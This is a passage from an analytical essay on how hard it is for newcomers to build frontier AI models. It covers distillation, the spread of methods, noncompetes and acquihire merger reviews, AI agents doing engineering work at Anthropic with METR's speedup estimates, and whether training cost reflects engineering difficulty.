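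Developers who had the software still needed chips. EleutherAI got free computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, but the model EleutherAI trained was still only a ninth of GPT-3's size. BigScience needed a €3 million grant from French research agencies to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer.

### Open models and distillation

A developer that downloads an open model can skip pretraining and train the finished weights further for its own purposes, which takes far less compute and skill. But the developer then depends on whoever did the pretraining, and companies change their minds about publishing models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, while Baidu switched to open release with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but was moving towards closed ones by 2026.

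Distillation can transfer abilities from a model whose weights are secret. The word originally meant training on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, but now it usually means training on text the teacher generates, which anyone with access to the model can collect.

DeepSeek tested how much this helps by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. The table gives the percentage scores that Epoch AI cites for AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

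| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The distilled model with 7 billion weights kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. These savings leave out what DeepSeek first had to spend to make R1.

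Epoch AI estimates the savings for broader ability from two indirect comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These comparisons measure savings in tokens and in weights, neither of which converts neatly into compute. The essay concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by several times.

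A developer can try to distil another developer's model without the owner's permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

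Epoch AI lists several limits to distillation. Very small models can't learn everything a large teacher model can do, and distilled models may do well on popular tests but badly elsewhere. A leading company can keep its best model to itself or sell access only to chosen customers. The student model also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so its developer still needs the systems to run it. Distillation therefore replaces some of the skill needed for post-training, but the developer learns little from it about how to pretrain a better model than the teacher.

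### Knowing that it can be done

A developer that knows a method works can put its best people and chips into copying it, even if it knows few details. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes soon ran a mile in under four minutes after the first runner did.

The clearest example of this skill spreading comes from biology. After DeepMind showed in late 2020 how well AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact network or how DeepMind had trained it. On a measure of how closely the predictions matched the real shapes, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. DeepMind published the missing details on the same day the academics published RoseTTAFold, so the academics had reached their score without them.

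Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

GPT-3 may have had the same effect on less settled rivals. One researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety lab thought it led other labs to pursue such models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. But Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, said that DeepMind had already started and that GPT-3 only added an organisational push.

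A rival's success saves a team from spending compute on directions that lead nowhere, though it does not make the team competent. The savings matter most to a developer that can make only one or two large attempts.

### Can copying close the gap?

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods or distilling models can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. If distillation made compute four times as effective, a developer with a tenth of the compute would still be behind by a factor of 2.5. Copied methods also help the leaders, and researchers move from universities and smaller companies to the leaders at least as readily as they move the other way. Informal exchange between people who live near each other also favours the companies around San Francisco.

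To give a sense of scale, the essay cites a study of other industries, which found that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This benefit is substantial, but market value is a poor guide to how much compute a borrowed method saves. The author admits that his evidence is limited, and he doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

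His argument is about developers that have skill but lack compute. A rich newcomer that already has the chips has more to gain from spillovers, because it needs only the knowledge and doesn't have to get ten times as much out of each chip as the leaders do. It doesn't matter much if the leaders benefit from the same papers and software, as long as the newcomer learns faster than they move ahead.

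### Why the barrier moves

In the April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, Sam Altman asked his colleagues how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. One answered that it might take five to ten people, presumably with OpenAI's code and its records of what went wrong the first time. Pretraining GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and some years, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a set of notes on the video.

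GPT-4.5 was hard to train because so much about it was new. The run was at first on course to take about two years, and it became manageable only as engineers fixed one problem after another. The skills needed also changed. In the extracts collected in *GPT-4.5*, staff recall that compute had been their main constraint up to GPT-4. With GPT-4.5, data began to limit them instead, so they expected to work more on getting models to learn more from the same text. Someone who had mastered the GPT-4 run would have had to learn how to do this along with everyone else.

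The knowledge behind each model becomes common, but a newcomer still faces a barrier because the leaders keep developing new methods. Suppose those methods take a year to reach the newcomer and the leaders release a clearly better model every six months. The newcomer is then always two models behind. If the methods reached it in six months, it would be one model behind. If they still took a year but the leaders released a new model every three months, it would be four behind, even though it was learning as quickly as before.

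### Secrecy, contracts and borders

The simplest way to slow the spread is to publish later or publish less. A senior member of OpenAI later said that the company had GPT-3 for months before it released the paper. But secrets can leak, and a journalist seems to have written about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it.

Employers can also use noncompete clauses to restrict where people work next. During Google DeepMind's six to twelve months of paid leave, some of a researcher's knowledge can go out of date, but she keeps her engineering skills. Noncompete clauses can be enforced in Britain but are void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

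Trade-secret law mainly protects against people who take files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, including software for making thousands of chips work together. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. But courts can do least to stop the spread of tacit knowledge. Cases about what someone remembers are much harder to win, because employees are generally free to use the skills they gained in an earlier job.

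Immigration and travel restrictions may matter more for governments and for companies outside the United States. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers. The fee is trivial compared with a leading researcher's pay but significant for a young company hiring ten junior engineers. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek held some employees' passports, which kept them from traveling abroad freely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these restrictions slows the spread of skill.

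### Hiring a whole team

A company that hires a whole team gets the knowledge its members share, which it could not get by hiring one or two of them. Large technology companies have done this by recruiting most of a start-up's staff and paying to license its technology, while leaving the start-up in existence. Such a deal resembles a merger in practice but may not be covered by merger rules.

Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's team in March 2024 was the first such case in AI to go through a full legal analysis in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry that July. The British test for a merger is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. An enterprise can be just a group of employees and their know-how, if these allow a business activity to continue. In its published summary, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees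 of Inflection*, the CMA reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger "even without further assets".

The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, because it did not expect competition to suffer. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many of its rivals but had failed to attract or keep many users, and competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing. The team had evidently learned to build a competitive model, but that skill alone was not enough to make the company a serious competitor.

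Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the same deal. According to MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection deal to escape EU review despite national requests* (2024), the Commission also thought it qualified as a merger. But on September 3 the EU's highest court had ruled that a national authority can refer a small deal to the Commission only if the authority itself has the power to examine it. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, had worried that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative newcomer, but it lacked that power and withdrew its request. The other six countries withdrew theirs too, and the Commission never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition.

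American authorities became interested later. Companies there must report mergers worth more than $133.9 million (the 2026 threshold) before completing them, but those that hire a team and license its technology often believe they have nothing to report. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was starting to examine such deals. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) quotes another commissioner, Mark Meador, describing the worry that companies hire people mainly to keep them from rivals as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor." Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the agency had got better at finding out about these deals early, which matters because they are difficult to undo.

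In the largest American case, Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it would pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hire Groq's founder and several other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal.

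Deals like these move skill from newcomers to established companies, the opposite of what happened when Mistral's founders left Meta and DeepMind. The deals may still encourage some engineers to start companies, since a start-up that fails to find customers can sell its team's services for hundreds of millions of dollars. But the buyer can't be sure the team will stay, as Google found when Shazeer left.

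## Does AI that does engineering work lower the barrier?

AI models now write, test and debug much of the code that engineers used to write, and anyone can pay to use the public ones. A newcomer short of engineers could therefore use them to do some of the missing work. Most of the detailed evidence on how much of this work models can do comes from inside Anthropic, which sells such models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to list its shares in November 2026.

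### What Anthropic counts

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff carry out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in them on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it.

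Claude graded its own contribution, and its 26% share of the work may have been easier or harder than the rest. The supervisors were Anthropic engineers, who can often tell when a result is wrong, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work Claude could lead for a team that can't spot such errors.

The compute figures show how Anthropic divided its chips between AI development and safety research during one week in July. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of chips it gets doesn't reliably measure the effort put into it. One week of data also can't show how fast research compute is growing, which matters a lot for judging what AI has contributed.

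Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Even if AI writes a large share of Anthropic's code, that doesn't mean the company needs fewer engineers. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was 1.6 times as much as the typical engineer merged per day in 2024, although software generated some of that 20% automatically. Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

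### What agents can do with little help

Anthropic's tests come closer to showing which jobs a team could hand over to AI. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

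This kind of work makes fuller use of chips, but the starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement. Meta used about 40% of its chips' peak speed when it trained Llama 3 405B, so the same calculations could have run at most about 2.5 times as fast on those chips at the same precision. Anthropic also warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

Claude has fixed at least one problem at much larger scale. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Hugging Face's team had to eliminate possible causes similarly when SmolLM3's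 training kept slowing down.

On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic chose to publish this success, so it may not be typical.

Agents have also run a whole research project. In April 2026 Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, with about $18,000 of compute.

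That is $22.50 an hour. But the agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, a common problem with small tests.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, for instance while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

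A beginner would presumably make bad decisions more often than Anthropic's researchers do, so a model that decides less well than the researchers could still help a beginner. But the beginner would have to know when to follow its advice, and none of these tests put an inexperienced person in charge. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent for early signs of whether people without formal coding experience can direct agents through complex technical work, but says it doesn't have a full answer yet.

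Apart from the crashed jobs, the tests were also tiny by frontier standards. The agents' research project cost $18,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent the 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3 405B for about half an hour.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much all this has sped up Anthropic's progress. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

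Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

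Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

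Readers can't check the rest of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is right, some of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a competitor could use after reading it, rather than tacit knowledge that only its engineers have.

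METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, which, if true, would mean that Anthropic still needed skilled people more than anything else.

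Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that hiring could have done it. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She assumes that labour and research compute contribute equally to better algorithms, which means researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²).

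Cotra thinks the figure may now be nearer 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside, which hiring more people, however many, probably couldn't match. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate the speedup of their own work, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

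Even so, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff described "signs of life" in that direction. METR gave no separate estimates for the different stages of training, so its assessment can't show whether AI helps more with keeping a cluster running or with finding a better training recipe. The difference matters to a newcomer because public software already does much of the work of keeping a cluster running.

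### How much of the speedup comes from chips?

Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so extra compute becomes more valuable. If the price of compute stays the same, the company does best to multiply its research compute by K too. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. If K is 2, the productivity gain alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.37, which doubles the original rate.

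Tadepalli therefore splits METR's 80% in the ratio 55 to 45. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. With exponents that match OpenAI's 2024 spending (0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute), AI's share would be only about a third.

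The price of compute probably doesn't stay the same, as Tadepalli admits. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost it more than the last. But to support METR's figure, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, which would raise AI's share of the joint effect from 55% to about 80%.

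Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe. But this is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and figures for its research compute over the past year would be much better evidence. Some researchers' comments to METR fit the argument, including one from a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

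METR and Tadepalli may partly be describing the same events in different ways. If the extra chips were useful only because AI had made researchers more productive, one can reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But a newcomer still has to pay for both the AI and the chips. If rented agents made its engineers four times as productive, then by Greenblatt's formula its research would go 2.1 times as fast with the chips it already had, and four times as fast if it also had four times the research compute.

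Tadepalli's argument also implies a smaller speedup of researchers than Cotra suggests. If research compute grew in step with researchers' productivity, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with researchers 2 to 3 times as productive, rather than 4 to 9 times.

### Renting skill by the hour

Some of this evidence favours newcomers. A company that rents agents doesn't have to outbid OpenAI for staff, compensate them for shares they leave behind or wait out a noncompete clause. An agent at $22.50 an hour costs about an eighth as much as a junior OpenAI researcher who earns $350,000 for 2,000 hours of work. If agents can also find faults in a cluster and speed up training code, a rich entrant could need fewer of the people it finds hardest to hire.

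Anthropic similarly argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources". Money can buy both, so a government with plenty of chips would have less reason to worry about engineers leaving for a private lab.

But the leaders can use the same kind of agents, and theirs are better. Anthropic's staff use the company's new models before the public does, including some that it never releases. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. That figure is very rough, and a rich entrant would have far more compute than an ordinary user. Even so, developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax have far less than Anthropic.

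Chips for running agents may also become harder to get. Epoch AI thinks the top labs' share of the world's AI compute could grow substantially within a few years. And if the leaders are moving twice as fast, a newcomer that trails them by six months is as far behind in capability as one that trailed by a year used to be.

How much AI agents lower the barrier depends largely on whether they make skilled engineers more productive or do the work without them. For example, an established company might have 175 skilled engineers and an entrant 20. If AI makes every engineer four times as productive, the companies have the equivalent of 700 and 80 engineers, and the established company still has almost nine times the entrant's capacity. If each company can instead run agents that do the work of 500 engineers without skilled supervision, the totals are 675 and 520, and the established company has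 only about 1.3 times the entrant's capacity.

But if the established company has ten times as many chips and runs agents equal to 5,000 engineers, it has the equivalent of 5,175 engineers to the entrant's 520, a wider gap than at the start. Agents that replace engineers would therefore turn a shortage of skill into a shortage of compute. That would help an entrant like Meta, which had the chips, much more than one like Mistral, which had the engineers.

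For now, agents seem to do some of both. They can replace an engineer who tunes code or tracks down a fault, but people still lead most of Anthropic's work and set its direction. The human part can also become more important as the rest gets faster. If AI does 90% of a job ten times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed, the job takes 19% as long as before, and people's work takes up more than half of that time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where code review became a bottleneck when Claude began writing most of the code.

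An entrant with few experienced people would be weakest at that remaining part. It could rent agents to try ten recipes at once, but someone would still have to decide which result to trust before spending tens of millions of dollars on the full run.

### What would show who gains more

The clearest evidence that AI lowers the barrier would be a company that reached the frontier using public models for engineering work and no veterans of leading labs. xAI, whose founders were experienced, took less than two and a half years. If a company without such people did it in one year, the models' engineering work would be the most likely explanation, although the company would also have had better papers and public software than xAI had in 2023.

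Release dates could make an entrant look closer to the leaders than it is. An entrant that matches a public model three months after its release may be six months behind if the leader's engineers had used that model for three months before release. In its assessment, METR instead dated each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which also lets it date models the company never released.

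The number of people who work on each model would also be useful to know. If teams of 20 started producing models as close to the frontier as Gemini 3 or DeepSeek's V3, which took teams of about 150 or more, agents would probably be doing work that once needed scarce engineers. A company's total headcount is a worse guide, because the company may respond to each person getting more done by hiring more people. DeepSeek's hiring plans for 2026 suggest that it didn't expect agents to replace its staff soon.

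## How well does training cost measure the difficulty?

Outsiders can't see how skilled a developer's engineers are, but they can estimate what a model cost to train, so they often use that to judge how hard it was to build. DeepSeek's $5.6 million made it look as if anyone could train a frontier model, while forecasts of billion-dollar runs suggest that almost nobody will. But different ways of counting the cost can give figures that differ 20-fold for the same model, and a skilled team spends less than a clumsy one to get the same result.

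### What GPT-4 cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out, the last of them in 2023. They started from what the chips, servers and network cost to buy. This equipment loses value as better chips appear, and they charged each training run for the value lost while it lasted:

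cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and r is the rate at which new chips improve for their price, which the paper puts at 0.14 powers of ten per year. That makes r × ln 10 about 0.32, so a run that occupies a chip for a whole year costs 32% of the chip's value at the start, plus electricity.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. Outsiders believe that the chips were roughly two years old when training began and that the run took about three months. If so, the hardware was worth $420 million by the time training began, and three months of use cost $34 million. Adding electricity brings the total close to the $40 million they give for GPT-4, the most expensive run they found.

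Both $40 million and $800 million are correct, but they measure different costs. A newcomer that wants its own cluster has to raise the $800 million. If it buys new chips, trains for three months and fails, the chips are still worth about $740 million by the same formula, so it has lost some $60 million plus electricity and salaries. That loss may matter more than the $800 million to a company deciding whether to enter.

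A newcomer can also rent chips. Multiplying chip-hours by cloud prices gives costs about twice as high on average as counting the cost of owned chips, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. For a single model the gap can be much wider. The 2024 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, used cloud prices and put GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Cottier and colleagues put Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than their figure for GPT-4, but they had to guess the cost of Google's chips, which the company designs itself and doesn't sell. Which of the two models appears more expensive therefore depends on the method.

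These figures exclude the work before the final run. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, multiplying the final run's compute by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. By this count, GPT-4 used up about $90 million of hardware value and GPT-3 about $4 million. Adding salaries brings the estimate for GPT-4 well above $100 million, which is consistent with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that it cost more than that amount.

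### Why salaries are a poor guide to scarcity

Research staff made up 29–49% of development cost in the four cases, or 19–33% excluding equity. These percentages are not a direct measure of how much skill went into a model, because they depend on two guesses. The study had lists of contributors but no record of their hours, so it assumed that each person typically spent 20% of their working time on the model. It also assumed a median pay package of $330,000. On these assumptions, GPT-4's 284 contributors equal about 57 full-time people, who cost $19 million a year. By 2026, Anthropic's staff cost more than $1.2 million each on average, and at that rate the same 57 people would cost about $68 million a year.

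GPT-3 had 25 contributors. Between the two models, the number of contributors rose 11-fold and the hardware cost rose about 22-fold. Staff's share of the total cost hardly changed.

More recent figures suggest a smaller share, at least at Anthropic. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A year at that rate would pay for 33,000 people at Anthropic's average staff cost, many more than it employs. (A lot of this compute serves customers rather than research.)

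An input can account for little of a project's cost and still delay the whole project. Electricity was only 2–6% of development cost, yet Cottier and colleagues warn that developers may struggle to get enough power for larger clusters. Ben Cottier noted in 2022 that the same is true of engineers.

Spending on salaries can even be lower where the shortage of engineers is worse. Suppose two companies each need 20 experienced engineers at $1 million a year. One hires all 20 and spends $20 million, while the other can find only five and spends $5 million. Judged by spending alone, the second company's project would seem to need less skill, even though the company is 15 engineers short.

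### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost, DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3, covers only the final run. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all of them for pretraining, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, but many people who repeated the number left this out.

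The cost of the missing experiments is hard to estimate. They cost between $1 million and $17 million if Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 applies, but about $50 million if DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI is thought to have done in 2024, with 90% going to experiments.

The figure leaves out salaries too. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2 and credited 148 people with research and engineering on it. If each person cost $150,000 a year and spent half a year on V3, the total would be about $11 million, twice the cost of the final run.

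DeepSeek also owned its chips rather than renting them. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, which is a guess, the 2,048 H800s cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that all of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's servers cost more than $1 billion. V3 also depended on software that High-Flyer's engineers wrote for their older cluster, the research behind V2, the collection and cleaning of 14.8 trillion tokens, and an early version of R1 whose answers DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

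The $5.6 million figure is about what DeepSeek would have had to pay to train V3 a second time, with the same people, code and data and with every decision already made. A newcomer with none of these would have to pay at least that much, and probably far more.

MiniMax published a similar figure in 2025, reporting that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model had cost $534,700 in chip rent. That covers three weeks on 512 chips but excludes the cost of working out what to run on them.

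### The experiments behind the final run

The published cost of a final training run can greatly understate the compute bill for development. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. If the final run is less than half of the total, the full compute bill is more than double the published cost. OpenAI's reported split would mean multiplying by ten, which is well above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues took mainly from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, all from 2022 or earlier. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 falls within that range, at about 1.6, but it is a small model with a standard design.

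Less wealthy companies do this too. MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax 的中报魔术*.

There is no correct way to divide this spending among models, though. Some experiments fail, some contribute to a model two generations later, and some benefit other companies, as when Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design. A company's total research spending over a year or two is more meaningful than the "true cost" of any one model, but few companies publish that figure.

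### Does cost follow difficulty over time?

The cost of frontier models and the difficulty of building them have risen together. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and more expensive runs have involved more chips, more breakdowns and larger teams. OpenAI needed 25 people for GPT-3 and hundreds for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

Cost and difficulty have also fallen together for a model of fixed quality. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, the $40 million cost of training GPT-4 would fall to about $1.1 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. As for difficulty, OpenAI's staff thought that five to ten of them could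 retrain GPT-4.

Training cost is only a rough measure of engineering difficulty. A tenfold rise in cost does not mean the work has become ten times as hard, because software has taken over much of it. Between 150 and 200 people worked on pretraining for Gemini 3, which may be no more than OpenAI had for GPT-4 three years earlier, although the 284 names for GPT-4 also cover other kinds of work.

### Does it follow difficulty across models?

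The match is worse among models of about the same age. The table compares training compute, which largely determines the cost of the final run, with the number of people the developers credited. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 284 |
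| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 14 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 | 941 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | over 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 148 |

Larger training runs tend to credit more contributors. But Falcon 180B and DeepSeek-V3 took about the same compute, and DeepSeek credited ten times as many people. Part of the gap exists because developers differ in whom they credit. For example, Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of Gemini's 941 contributors had each spent about 1% of their time on it. The rest of the gap reflects the extra engineering in DeepSeek-V3. Falcon was a large but fairly ordinary model, while DeepSeek's engineers changed the model, the number format and the communication between chips all at once.

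Some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, are cheap to train because they learned from an expensive "teacher" model. In an essay with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. Most counts include only the student's training, leaving out the teacher's training and the computation the teacher does while teaching. Producing training text with models can also be a large part of the total, and took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4.

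Reasoning models show that training cost can understate the difficulty. Epoch AI and its co-authors think that the extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Along with longer thinking time, it raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%, and they judge that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI was the first to make this work, so it was evidently hard in 2024, yet it would have added very little to the cost of the final run.

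### Does it follow difficulty across developers?

Comparing developers by cost is the least reliable use of the measure, because skill makes training cheaper.

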